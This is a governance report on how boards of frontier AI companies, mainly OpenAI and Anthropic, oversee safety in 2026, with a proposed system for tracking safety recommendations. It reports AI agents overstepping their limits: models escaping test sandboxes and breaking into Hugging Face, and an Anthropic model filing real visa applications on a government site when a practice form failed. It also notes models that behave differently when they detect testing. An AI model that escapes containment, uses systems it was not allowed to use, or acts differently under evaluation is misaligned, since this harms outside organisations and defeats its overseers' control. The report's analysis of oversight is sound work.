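The timing is weak evidence of board influence, since Paul Christiano had joined the committee about three weeks earlier. But OpenAI had spent the summer promising stricter standards, and another incident so soon after the Hugging Face incident would have been very damaging. Executives could easily have made the same choice without the board.

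The decisions about Hugging Face and the models that followed can be set out in order:

| When, in 2026 | Decision | Who made it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Months before July | Continue testing at speed after two employees' warnings | Executives |
| Late May | Let the agents continue after seeing them break the rules | An internal team, in Mowshowitz's reading |
| June 27 | Let the evaluation continue after an alert | Staff on call |
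| July 5–7 | Repair the shared service and restart evaluations | Security staff made the repairs; it is unclear who approved the restart |
| July 20–25 | Stop the evaluation, then stop training and running the main model involved | Not public, though response teams reported to executives |
| August | Pause some training and hold back the largest run | Not public |
| September | Shelve GPT-6.1 Astra | Not public |

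### The dismissed researchers' letter

On October 1, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni had also worked on the company's inquiry. A week later they published a letter to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council.

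As Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they were worried that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to raise concerns or work closely with outside experts. They made three recommendations:

1. OpenAI should keep its public commitment to place outside safety auditors within the company. Altman had promised on September 12 to give independent evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's.
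2. OpenAI should preserve people's ability to monitor its most advanced models, and should not go ahead with developments that reduce it further.
3. OpenAI should support open discussion between its safety researchers and outside groups, and should set out clearly how employees may work with those groups.

Part of the third recommendation, that OpenAI give its staff clear rules, would be easy to check. The second would be much harder to accept, because it could rule out a design that made models more capable but their reasoning harder to read, even if a competitor was already using that design. The researchers recognise this difficulty and call for coordination across the industry.

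OpenAI gave a very different account of the dismissals, stating that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". It told Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it did not give specific reasons or link the dismissals to METR or Hugging Face.

Korbak says OpenAI told him in person that the reason for his dismissal was how he had communicated with METR. Wang says she accidentally opened a sensitive email because the company had failed to remove access she no longer needed to an executive's inbox, and that she reported it within minutes. The letter denies that the three leaked information about OpenAI's models to the press. Outsiders cannot tell whether the dismissals were justified without the evidence from both sides, but the recommendations could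 be sound either way.

OpenAI responded to the letter with an internal memo and a public statement, according to Forlini. No reply from the committee has become public. The letter does meet the first part of the test, because it is dated and addressed directly to the directors. It is also one of the few safety recommendations to OpenAI's committee that outsiders can read in full.

The first recommendation overlaps with OpenAI's promise to the White House task force to hire an external auditor by the end of December. An auditor with a narrow contract might have much less access than the researchers wanted. If OpenAI gives auditors broad access, the government's deadline and Altman's earlier promise will both be plausible explanations, so crediting the committee would require evidence of its own decision.

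### The dispute over the preparedness team

OpenAI's preparedness team assessed whether new models could cause catastrophic harm and designed ways to contain the risk. The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July and given its work to senior staff in other teams. Constantin (2026) repeated the story for The Next Web in *OpenAI preparedness team*, then added OpenAI's denial the next day.

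A spokesperson said the team still existed, with separate leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report. The two sides seem to agree that different people now lead the work on different risks, but disagree about whether that amounts to disbanding the team.

It is unclear whether anyone still puts the separate risks together before the directors are briefed. By OpenAI's account, Jain can do this. If the Financial Times is right, the committee may have to combine several specialist reports itself, which part-time directors would find difficult. There is no public record that the committee approved the new arrangement or that OpenAI consulted it beforehand.

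### Anthropic's postponed training run

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns from very large amounts of text and other data. Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic would use the time to improve security and alignment, and that no incident had prompted the delay. Smaller-scale research continued.

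Anthropic also stopped general releases of new frontier models until it had improved the filters that block misuse. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making models more capable.

No scandal or earlier promise forced these changes in practice. Anthropic had once committed to pausing training if its models became too powerful for it to control, but it withdrew that commitment in February 2026, as Axios noted. It is therefore more plausible that the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust made the difference here than in OpenAI's case, where a company rule already required a slowdown.

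But there is no public evidence that either of them asked for the delay, and Amodei had his own reasons for it. In September he had called for the industry to slow down, and in the November essay he proposed laws that would make developers wait before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He would look more convincing in asking for such laws if his own company had already waited.

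Anthropic's rules would not necessarily reveal the board's influence either, because they cover decisions to go ahead with a model but not decisions to wait. The announcement might have looked the same whether Amodei had acted alone or the trustees had pressed him for months in their regular briefings.

### What silence can mean

There is no public case of a board committee or trust delaying a release at a frontier AI company. Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's committee, declined to tell O'Brien in 2025 whether the committee had ever halted or changed a release, because its proceedings were confidential.

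When board reviews are confidential, outsiders may not be able to tell an active committee from an idle one. Directors still have good reasons for confidentiality. Staff and executives may be franker if their words will not appear in the press, and a description of a model's weaknesses could help attackers.

The lack of publicly known cases is stronger evidence that a committee has changed nothing if such decisions usually become public. Suppose a committee has forced changes to five releases, and each decision had a 10% chance of becoming known. There would be a 59% chance that outsiders had heard of none of them. Someone who initially thought it equally likely that the committee had forced five changes or none should then lower the probability of five only to 37%. If each decision had a 50% chance of becoming known, that probability should fall to 3%.

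OpenAI may be closer to the second case. In September alone, newspapers obtained emails from its staff and learned that it had cancelled a model. But a decision by a few directors may leak less easily than an argument involving dozens of employees.

In their letter, Korbak and colleagues write that Balesni worked on commitments to keep models monitorable "in coordination and discussion with board members and the C-suite". So at least some directors were talking to safety staff about a specific problem, contact that outsiders would not normally see. It is unclear from the letter whether those directors belonged to the committee or whether their involvement changed anything.

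Executives may also fix problems because they expect directors to ask about them. If an executive delays a launch to avoid an awkward meeting, the committee has influenced the outcome but has no decision to record. This could be the most common way boards matter, and it is almost impossible to observe. But when two employees warned OpenAI's executives about monitoring, the prospect of questions from the committee did not persuade them to slow down.

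OpenAI also has reasons both to publicise the committee's work and to keep quiet about it. If the directors had ordered the August pause, saying so would have reassured the attorneys general who insisted on the committee's powers, but it would also have suggested that executives had wanted to continue. The company mentioned the committee's oversight in July but not in its August announcements, which is weak evidence that executives made the August decisions themselves.

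| Case | Did it reach the board? | Is there a recorded decision? | Did practice change? | Would it have happened anyway? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's 2024 review: an independent committee | Yes | Yes | Yes, but only in who oversees safety | Perhaps later |
| OpenAI's 2024 review: the other four areas | Yes | Yes, in general terms | Partly, and hard to trace | Unclear |
| Employees' warnings before Hugging Face | No evidence | No | No | Does not apply |
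| OpenAI's action plan after Hugging Face | Yes, by late July | None public | Yes | Probably |
| OpenAI's training pause | Probably, through briefings | None public | Yes | Probably, because of the break-in and the company's own rule |
| The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | Not known | None public | Yes | Not known |
| The dismissed researchers' letter | Yes, in October 2026 | None public | No evidence | Does not apply |
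| Anthropic's delay | Not known | None public | Yes | Quite possibly, given Amodei's own views |

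## How far does the hospital evidence apply to AI companies?

Hospital research is a fair guide to how directors behave, but AI companies can't use it to estimate how much harm board review would prevent. Directors in both settings work part-time, depend on executives for information and can mistake a recommendation marked as closed for a solved problem. But AI companies have fewer incidents to count than hospitals, change their products faster and often lose more by waiting. Their main advantage is that they can fix many problems in software and test the result hundreds of times.

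| | Hospitals | Frontier AI companies | Is board review more or less likely to work in an AI company? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harm | Common, with official statistics | Few known serious incidents and no agreed count | Less |
| Pace | Most equipment and routines last for years | Major new models every few months | Less for checks on one model, more for fixes in software |
| Regulation | Inspectors, accreditors and published results | Mostly voluntary promises, with some new laws | Less |
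| Directors' expertise | Often some clinicians on the board | Specialists on some boards | Depends on the company |
| Secrecy | Many results are public | Most findings are confidential | Less, though directors can see more than outsiders |
| Commercial pressure | Money is short, but rivals seldom gain much from a delay | A delay can hand customers to a rival | Less, though directors have more to correct |

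### Incidents that are hard to count

A hospital board can track infection rates because patients catch infections in most months. An AI company's board might go a year without a serious incident and not know whether the safeguards worked or the company was lucky.

They may not have a reliable count either. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, Turner and Scorah, 2026) points out that OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in only after Hugging Face had announced it. The public later learned of incidents involving a German-language wiki, an Australian Medicare site and websites of US government agencies. OpenAI kept at least one incident quiet for weeks, until outside investigators found it.

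Counts of published incidents partly measure how open a company is. If a board committee made its company disclose every incident, that company would look more dangerous than a competitor whose directors never asked for disclosure.

AI companies have much better records of what happened than hospitals do. Computers can log every command an agent runs, whereas a hospital seldom has a recording of a nurse picking up the wrong drug. If someone reads those logs, directors could use them to learn from near misses.

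### Models that change faster than boards meet

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) reports that major models come out roughly every 110 days, based on 2024 data. At that rate, a committee that meets quarterly would have about one meeting per release, and three models could come out between annual audits.

Gomez and colleagues judge that the results of checks on a model's behaviour go out of date quickly, because people keep finding new ways around its safeguards. Results of checks on access controls and monitoring last longer, and results of checks on who may stop a release last longest. Part-time directors can therefore contribute most on the slower-changing matters, such as the leaking sandbox in the earlier example, where the route to the internet was open whichever model was running.

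Strong actions can also be quicker to carry out at an AI company than in a hospital. A hospital may have to rebuild a room, while engineers may need only a day to block a network route by default. This helps directors who reject a weak action and ask for a stronger one, because the company may be able to make the change easily.

### Regulators and secrecy

The American hospitals in the surveys already had accreditors, and Medicare published the hospitals' results. The surveys therefore compared boards that all worked alongside outside supervision. Nobody knows whether a board would achieve as much with less outside supervision. Directors might have more problems left to find, but executives would have less reason to fear the consequences of ignoring them.

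Outside checks on AI companies are also narrow. Gomez and colleagues write that outside evaluators mostly test particular models, and they found little evidence that anyone outside examines a company's governance or its compliance with its own safety framework. These checks also largely miss risks from using a model inside the company before release. The Hugging Face incident began during such internal use, which directors may be the only people outside management with the authority to ask about.

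The EU's code of practice partly uses that authority. Signatories have to report the results of their checks on risk management to the board or an equivalent body, but they can choose who does the checking.

Directors have an advantage over outside reviewers when a company needs to keep material secret. A company has good reason to limit who can examine its code or model files, because a thief could use them. Gomez and colleagues explain that auditors with more technical access can do better work but add to the security risk. In-house auditors reduce that risk, but they are less independent. A company can also compromise by letting outsiders work in a secure room, or limiting what they can see and for how long.

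But secrecy leaves AI companies' directors without benchmarks. When the El Camino committee worried about injuries to women giving birth, it could compare the hospital with the rest of the county. An AI company's directors usually can't find out how often a competitor's models escape from their test environments, so they can't tell whether their own company's rate is unusually high.

### Experts under pressure to release

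OpenAI's safety committee includes Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano, so it may well understand technical reports better than many hospital committees understand medical ones. But *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that only three of 12 companies had oversight by a board-level risk committee. In most cases the chief executive kept substantial discretion over whether to go ahead with a model.

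In the same evaluation, OpenAI tied for the highest score on this part of its framework, with 90%. Seven months later, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. This shows that good written rules are weak evidence of good practice, though one incident doesn't prove that the committee was useless.

Expert directors at AI companies also have less established knowledge to draw on than those at hospitals. A hospital director can ask how many heart attack patients received the treatment that guidelines recommend. Schuett (2023) notes in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* that good practice in AI is still emerging. A specialist will ask better questions than a banker would, but may have no accepted standard for judging the answers.

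An AI company that holds back a model for three months may lose customers to a competitor. Jonas Schuett argues that a pause would cost so much that the people involved have a strong incentive to decide that their safeguards are adequate. That could make board review especially valuable, but shareholders can also pressure directors. OpenAI's agreement with California offers an unusual protection by barring the committee from considering shareholders' financial interests on safety matters.

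Schuett replies that haste can also be costly. Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value after its chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. But investors could see those mistakes. They can't punish a company for a weakness it hasn't disclosed, so the stock market gives executives less reason to fix hidden problems.

### Why nobody can repeat the hospital studies

Suppose effective board review halved an AI company's rate of serious incidents, from an average of one a year to one every two years. That benefit would be much larger than the difference in the 2006 hospital survey, where the death rate was only a tenth lower at hospitals with a quality committee.

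Even so, researchers would struggle to detect it. Incidents happen irregularly, so a company with an average of one a year might have none this year and three the next. Suppose the researchers want an 80% chance of finding a significant difference with a two-sided test at the 5% level. A standard approximation for the number of company-years needed on each side is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)<sup>2</sup> × (1 + 0.5) / (1 − 0.5)<sup>2</sup> ≈ 47

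The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detecting the difference. The formula adds the two incident rates, 1 and 0.5, because more incidents bring more random variation, and uses the difference between them because a larger gap is easier to detect. Another common approximation gives 46 company-years on each side. With three companies per side, the study would take more than 15 years. After five years, it would have only about a one-in-three chance of detecting the difference.

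A real study would probably take even longer. A single faulty testing system could cause several incidents at one company, and if such clusters doubled the random variation, the study would take about 31 years, by which time almost everything about the companies and their models would have changed. A shorter study could detect only a very large effect. For example, if board review prevented nine out of ten incidents, the study would need about 11 company-years in each group, or just under four years with six companies split evenly.

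There may also be no companies left for comparison, because all six signatories of the White House accord aim to hold a board committee meeting by the end of January. They are also due to hire auditors and, as Stan reports, to announce a timetable for technical safety controls. If incidents fell in 2027, nobody could tell which of these changes caused the drop.

Researchers could include companies that aren't signatories. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* credits three companies with board-level oversight, but a study comparing them with the other nine would still take almost nine years. One of the three is Naver, a South Korean internet company that differs from OpenAI in many ways besides its board.

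This kind of research is much easier in hospitals. Researchers would need about 23,000 patients in each group to have the same 80% chance of detecting a fall in the death rate from 6% to 5.4%, if the hospitals were otherwise alike. A hundred hospitals in each group, each treating 500 such patients a year, would reach that number in less than six months.

### What researchers could measure instead

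Research on AI company boards will have to measure steps toward safety, such as whether the company carries out a fix and someone independent verifies it, because these happen far more often than serious incidents. Suppose a company normally verifies 40% of its accepted recommendations within 90 days, and directors' attention raises this to 60%. Researchers would need only about 95 recommendations with that attention and 95 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

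A single company could run this experiment. It would set aside the urgent recommendations, which the committee should follow in any case, and split the rest at random into two halves. The committee would ask for evidence on one half, while managers handled the other as usual. A tester who didn't know which half was which would then check both. This would avoid the main weakness of the hospital surveys, which is that better hospitals may simply have had better boards.

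The experiment could make the committee look more useful than it was, because managers might take engineers away from the recommendations it didn't review to finish the ones it did. Researchers could partly check for this by comparing the unreviewed half with the company's earlier record. The results also might not apply to a company with a weaker committee or a more reluctant chief executive.

A verified fix doesn't necessarily prevent harm, as the many posters and training sessions in hospitals show. But AI companies can often test whether the danger is gone. In the sandbox example, models reached the internet in 3 of 200 runs, or 1.5%. If engineers made a change and no model reached the internet in the next 200 runs, that would be fairly good evidence of an improvement, because the chance of that result would be only about 5% if the true rate were still 1.5%.

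Tests of a model's behaviour need more caution. David Robinson, a former member of OpenAI's safety team, warns that models are getting better at noticing when they are being tested and might behave differently in real use, according to Japan Today's *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants*. This matters less for the sandbox, where a tester can try the blocked route directly without relying on the model.

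### Can AI companies check themselves?

The accord's signatories have accepted internal controls, auditors and board committees as a base for safety, but not necessarily as enough. Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed the accord and later proposed laws that would go much further.

Schuett makes the fullest case for the internal part of this arrangement. He relies on the Three Lines Model, a common way of dividing responsibility for risk, which he had already applied to AI in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022). The first line is the people who build and run the products, and they are responsible for managing the risks. Specialists in the second line help them and challenge their decisions. Internal auditors, the third line, take no part in this work and report directly to the board on whether the other two lines are doing their jobs.

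In the sandbox example, the head of safety might tell directors that tests had found no leaks. An internal auditor would examine whether those tests could have found one. Schuett also thinks auditors could give worried employees someone to approach who doesn't answer to the chief executive. Studies in other industries link internal audit to stronger controls and better fraud prevention, but this could also be because well-run companies invest more in auditing.

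Schuett acknowledges that internal audit slows people down, that executives often find informal ways to influence it, and that few people understand both auditing and AI. He calls internal audit an "obvious first step" and argues that governments will eventually need to regulate developers because they should not "grade their own homework".

Koch and his co-authors, who between them have worked at a frontier AI company and helped whistleblowers, trust internal checks much less. They argue that under voluntary rules a company will share only what it wants to. Their main example is OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers within days of signing the accord. One of them, Mikita Balesni, says he was told that the company no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. OpenAI gives a different reason, but if Balesni is right, the dismissals could discourage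 the people auditors and directors would rely on.

Robinson led the drafting of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and oversaw safety reports for 12 major launches before resigning in October 2026. In an essay for The Atlantic, he wrote that learning by trial and error "guarantees periodic failures", and that these were growing as models became more capable (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026). He wants AI companies to work like the aviation and nuclear industries, with several layers of safeguards, so that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster.

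According to a summary by the Chinese technology site ifanr, Robinson thinks the problem goes deeper than particular rules or new laws. He blames the company's culture, which a board can influence through whom it appoints and what it pays them for. His essay is therefore a better argument for a demanding board than against one. But airlines and nuclear plants also have regulators that can shut them down, and a company that copied only their internal safeguards would lack that outside check.

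OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its monitoring (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*).

Critics and defenders of internal oversight disagree more about what happens when it becomes inconvenient than about how it should be designed. Schuett expects independent auditors to bring directors bad news that executives would leave out. Koch's examples suggest that such news may never reach directors, because employees who pass it on risk their jobs. Neither side can settle this from public evidence, since nobody outside OpenAI knows what its directors had heard about the incidents it disclosed late.

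They also differ on whether companies will accept a large cost for safety without outside force. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is evidence that they sometimes will. Its slow disclosure of earlier incidents suggests the opposite, although a company might be willing to delay a product but reluctant to admit a mistake.

There is a smaller disagreement about whether people outside AI companies already have the expertise needed. Robinson wrote of the necessary safeguards that "AI companies don't know how – but other people do". Schuett also wants developers to borrow from older industries, but warns that methods for auditing frontier AI don't yet exist. Both could be right, since a nuclear plant engineer would know how to arrange backup safeguards but not how to tell whether a model was hiding its abilities.

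The external auditors due to start work under the accord could supply some of the missing facts by listing the serious problems they find and checking how many had already appeared in the directors' papers. If most had, Schuett's confidence in internal reporting would look reasonable. If most were new to the directors, Koch would have much stronger evidence than the dismissals provide.

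## How should an AI company track its safety recommendations?

An AI company should keep a single register of its safety findings and recommendations. Each entry should stay on the directors' list until someone independent has confirmed that the fix works and tested it again months later. No frontier AI company has publicly shown a complete system of this kind, though OpenAI and Anthropic have built or promised parts of one. Nobody has tested which deadlines or meeting schedules work best, so a company should be ready to change the ones it starts with.

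### What goes into the register

The register should include findings from model evaluations, incident reviews, outside evaluators, internal audit and staff warnings. If each source has a separate list, directors may not notice that the same weakness appears on three of them. The company should also accept reports from outsiders affected by its models. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), voluntary guidance from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, recommends this.

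The register should also include near misses. The agencies define a near miss as an event that did not become an incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. For example, a tester might find a way out of a sandbox before any model has used it. A company that records only what the law requires would leave out a great deal. According to GovAI's policy brief *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, Californian officials said that even the Hugging Face break-in fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting.

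The company should add a finding to its register as soon as someone makes it, even if nobody has thought of a solution. A register that accepted only finished recommendations might have excluded the emails in which two OpenAI employees warned about poor monitoring. Any employee should be able to add an entry, and nobody should be able to delete one. Staff can merge duplicates if they keep the original reports, because it is useful to know how many people noticed the same problem.

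A monitoring system may raise thousands of automated alerts, so a company should record only those that a person judges real or cannot explain. The company should also recheck a random sample of the alerts that staff dismissed. That might have caught the genuine alert that OpenAI's staff let pass on June 27.

### What each entry records

Here is how an entry for the earlier example of a leaking sandbox might look:

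| Field | What it contains | The leaking sandbox |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Source | Who found the problem, when and how | A tester, in April, after models reached an outside website in 3 of 200 runs |
| Severity | Urgent, serious or routine, with a reason | Urgent, because a model could use the same route to attack another organisation |
| Owner | One named executive | The head of infrastructure |
| Deadline | Dates for a temporary fix and a lasting one | Close the route by hand within a day; change the default by September 30 |
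| Strength of action | The proposed change, and whether it is strong or weak | Strong: block the route by default in every new sandbox |
| Reply | Accept, amend, postpone or refuse, with reasons | Accepted |
| Evidence of completion | The test that will count as proof | Attempts to reach an outside website fail in all ten sandboxes |
| Independent check | Who repeated the test, and the result | A tester from another department finds one sandbox still open, so the owner has more work to do |
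| Later retest | The date and result of another test | Six months later, the route is open again at a new site |

Before the work starts, the owner and the person who raised the problem should agree on what evidence would show that it is done. Otherwise the owner can do something easier and argue that it was what everyone meant.

The US agencies advise developers to score the severity of incidents and near misses, but leave the details to future work, so a company needs its own scale. It could call a problem urgent if it might let a model seriously harm people outside the company, or might prevent staff from seeing or stopping what a model does. A problem would be serious if one more failure could make it urgent, and routine otherwise.

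Staff should base the grade on what could plausibly have happened, because the same route may be used for a harmless visit to a website or an attack on a hospital. The owner should not set the grade, since a lower grade means less work for them. If someone lowers it later, the entry should show who did so and why.

Owners could have two business days to reply to an urgent recommendation, ten for a serious one and thirty for a routine one. They should be free to refuse, but only for a reason that someone can check, such as "another safeguard already blocks this route", which an independent tester can test. They should not be able to refuse with an untestable reason such as "not a priority at present".

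### Who can close an entry

The owner can mark an entry closed, but it should stay on the directors' list. Someone who does not report to the owner then repeats the agreed test on the real system and marks the entry verified if the system passes. This checker could be an internal auditor, an outside evaluator or an engineer from another department.

The checker schedules a retest, normally for six months later, but sooner if the company changes something the fix depends on. Where possible, engineers should also build the test into their software so that it runs whenever someone creates a new sandbox. In the example, this would have exposed the old template on the day an engineer copied it.

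When a company refuses a safety recommendation, it should also record the assumptions behind the refusal and reopen the decision if they fail. Suppose it decides not to close a route to misuse because a monitoring tool would catch any misuse, and a year later engineers replace the tool. The reason for refusing has gone, but nobody may remember that the decision depended on the tool. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar rule for audits, under which a conclusion lapses when one of its main assumptions stops being true.

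When an entry becomes overdue, the software should notify the chief executive the next day and the chair of the board committee two weeks later. If the entry is urgent, it should notify both immediately. The owner may have a good reason for the delay, but someone else should decide whether to grant more time. The original deadline should stay visible, because otherwise an owner who has moved the date four times can appear to be on schedule.

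### Which entries can stop a release or a training run

An urgent entry should block the activity it concerns until a checker verifies the fix. The entry on the leaking sandbox would stop the company from running agents in that kind of sandbox, but not from releasing a translation tool that never uses one. An entry on a weakness in the filters against misuse would block a release, and one on a gap in monitoring could block a training run.

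The company has to write these rules before a launch depends on them. An executive should not be able to lift a block alone. The board committee, or its chair between meetings, could grant a temporary exception and record the reason.

OpenAI has moved some way towards such a rule for training. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 28, 2026), the company wrote that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It wanted this documentation to develop into safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, about how risky an activity is. OpenAI was still working on the framework and called safety cases an aspiration.

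The technical means of stopping a run already exist. OpenAI described its precautions from training to public release in *Managing frontier AI risk* on November 18. Training takes place without an internet connection, and work stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). OpenAI can also halt a model's output in its research systems within 35 seconds of a command. Its training pause in August showed that it will also accept a much longer stop.

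Deciding when to restart can be harder than stopping. The US agencies advise developers to verify and strengthen containment before agents resume work. OpenAI restarted its evaluations in July, days before the Hugging Face break-in. A blocking rule would have required an independent check before that restart. The rule might still have failed, because the people in charge did not understand what the agents had been doing and could have rated the problem as routine.

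A rule that blocks too much will also fail. If one entry rated "urgent" can halt a billion-dollar training run, managers will press colleagues to rate problems "serious" instead. The committee should therefore look closely at any entry downgraded shortly before a launch.

### How the person who raised a problem hears back

The person who raised the problem should receive the company's reply, the reasons for it and the results of the check and retest. They are often the best judge of whether the owner has fixed the real problem or an easier, related one. Someone who reports anonymously could use a case number to follow the entry. If the company can't share the details for security reasons, it can at least tell the person whether the fix passed.

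Anyone who disagrees with a refusal, a lower grade or a claim that work is complete should be able to appeal to the board committee without going through the executives who made the decision. The committee could promise an answer within ten business days, or within two for an urgent entry. It would need its own staff to prepare the cases.

OpenAI's rules provide some of this. Its *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) covers all personnel, allows anonymous reports and bans retaliation against people who raise concerns in good faith. A separate process, announced in September, lets employees appeal to senior leadership if they think the company should disclose an incident but are overruled. That doesn't help if senior leaders overruled them, as the case of the two employees who emailed OpenAI's top executives illustrates.

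An appeal cannot by itself protect someone's job, but the committee could check each year whether people who appealed lost their jobs, projects or access more often than their colleagues, and ask why in each case.

### When directors should hear about problems

If a committee meets every 13 weeks, a finding that arrives on a random day waits six and a half weeks on average for the next meeting. If papers are due a week beforehand, the average wait is seven and a half weeks. In that time, an AI company can train a model, start using it internally and have an accident with it. The UK's AI Security Institute observes in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that risks now emerge earlier, during development, so a review tied only to public release can come too late.

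Brundage and colleagues recommend matching the timing of reviews to how quickly things change. Governance and safety culture might need a thorough review once or twice a year. Training runs, releases and incidents should each trigger a review, while software should continuously monitor things that can change within hours, such as system settings. For a board committee, this could mean the following:

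| Event or date | What the directors receive | When |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A new frontier training run | Open entries on containment and monitoring | Before the run starts |
| First use of a new model inside the company | Open entries on what the model can access and how staff monitor it | Before anyone uses it |
| A public release | Open entries on the model and its safeguards, and any refusals | At least a week before |
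| An urgent incident or near miss | What happened, and what staff have stopped | The chair within a day, the other members within three |
| A verified fix fails its retest | The result and the plan for repairing it | The chair within two days |
| Every month | Numbers at each stage, and all overdue entries | On a fixed date |
| Every quarter | A full meeting with testers and outside evaluators | On a fixed date |
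| Every year | An outside audit of the register | On a fixed date |

Reviews triggered by events can fail if nobody reports the event. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) point out in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that many triggers are visible only inside the company, and that staff may disagree about what counts as one. The company could partly solve this with software that blocks a large training run until someone has sent the directors the list of open entries. Incidents are harder to handle this way because a person still has to recognise them.

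Directors could also receive so many updates that they stop reading them. Most updates should therefore fit on a page, and the company should contact the chair between meetings only about urgent matters.

### Forty recommendations and four percentages

Suppose a company receives 40 safety recommendations in the first quarter. It accepts 36, and their owners mark 28 as closed. Independent checkers verify 20 of those. Six months later they retest all 20 and find that 10 of the fixes still work.

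| Stage | Number | Share of the 40 | How managers could inflate it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accepted | 36 | 90% | Agree to everything in vague terms, or accept a weaker version |
| Closed | 28 | 70% | Choose reminders over redesigns, or split easy jobs into several entries |
| Verified | 20 | 50% | Pick a friendly checker, or let the checker read paperwork instead of testing the system |
| Still effective after six months | 10 | 25% | Warn staff before the retest, make the test easier, or delay tests likely to fail |

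All four percentages are accurate, so the company could truthfully announce that it had accepted 90% of its safety recommendations even though only a quarter had led to a lasting fix.

The board most needs the 25%, because only that figure counts lasting fixes. But directors should also see the other numbers, since each drop points to a different problem. They can read the reasons for the four refusals and decide whether they agree. Eight accepted recommendations are unfinished, perhaps because the engineers are busy with a launch. Another eight are closed but not verified, so either the checkers are short of time or the fixes failed. The ten fixes that stopped working are the most worrying, because everyone had good reason to think those problems were solved.

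Managers can also improve a percentage by changing what they divide by. They closed 28 recommendations, which is 78% of the 36 they accepted but 70% of the original 40. Checkers verified 20, which is 71% of those closed but 50% of the original 40. A reported "50%" is ambiguous too, because it could mean that checkers verified half of all the recommendations or that half of the verified fixes lasted. Directors should ask for the counts as well as the percentages, and always compare them with the original 40.

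The company should count each recommendation once, however many tasks it involves, because splitting entries can raise the closure rate without any more work being done. If 28 of 40 recommendations are closed, the closure rate is 70%. If managers then divide four of the closed recommendations into five tasks each, the register will contain 56 entries, 44 of them closed, and the rate will rise to 79%.

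The figures also need to cover the same group of recommendations over time. If a company mixes old entries with last week's, its percentage will fall whenever staff report a lot of new problems, which could discourage them from reporting any. And if ten of the 20 verified fixes had not reached their six-month retest, the 25% would not measure whether those ten had lasted.

A percentage doesn't show which dangers remain. Suppose six of the 40 recommendations were urgent and none of the six had a fix known to last. The board would still see 25%, because ten of the other recommendations did. Directors therefore need to see the urgent recommendations by name.

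The records also need some protection against false entries. An outside evaluator could choose five of the 20 verified entries at random and repeat the tests without warning the company. If six of the 20 were wrong when checkers marked them verified, the evaluator would have an 87% chance of finding at least one. The evaluator should repeat the tests soon after verification, because a failure months later could mean either that the original check was poor or that the fix had stopped working.

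Even the 25% would be a bad sole basis for bonuses. The easiest way to raise it is to receive easier recommendations, so a manager whose pay depended on it would have little reason to welcome difficult ones. Outside evaluators, whose pay does not depend on the result, should therefore make some of the recommendations.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic already do

OpenAI has set targets for how quickly it discloses safety incidents publicly. Fried and Sabin (2026) report in *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents* that any employee may flag a suspected case, which safety and alignment teams assign to one of three tracks. The company aims to publish cases that are ready for disclosure within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases, which usually involve other organisations, take longer and have no fixed target. Legal and security obligations can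 also delay the details.

These targets would improve on OpenAI's recent record. One of the six incidents it disclosed on September 16 dated from the previous October. Earlier, its leaders had known about an incident involving a wiki for weeks before the public did, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. But the Hugging Face break-in would probably have fallen on the slow track, because it involved another company. It is also unclear when the six or 12 days begin. Under the EU's code of practice, by contrast, the deadlines for reporting to the authorities start when a company becomes aware of an incident. The deadline for a serious cybersecurity breach, for example, is five days.

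Follow-through also requires fixing the cause of an incident after disclosing it. OpenAI could publish an incident on the sixth day and leave its cause in place for a year without missing either target. OpenAI could easily build a register from the same process, though, since staff already flag each case and sort it by how much investigation it needs. It would have to add an owner, a deadline for the fix and a later test for each case.

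Anthropic has published reviews of its own incidents. In October it disclosed that a model it was testing had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website in May and August. The model was supposed to fill in a practice form, but the form did not load, so it found the real one. None of the applications was processed, and Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026).

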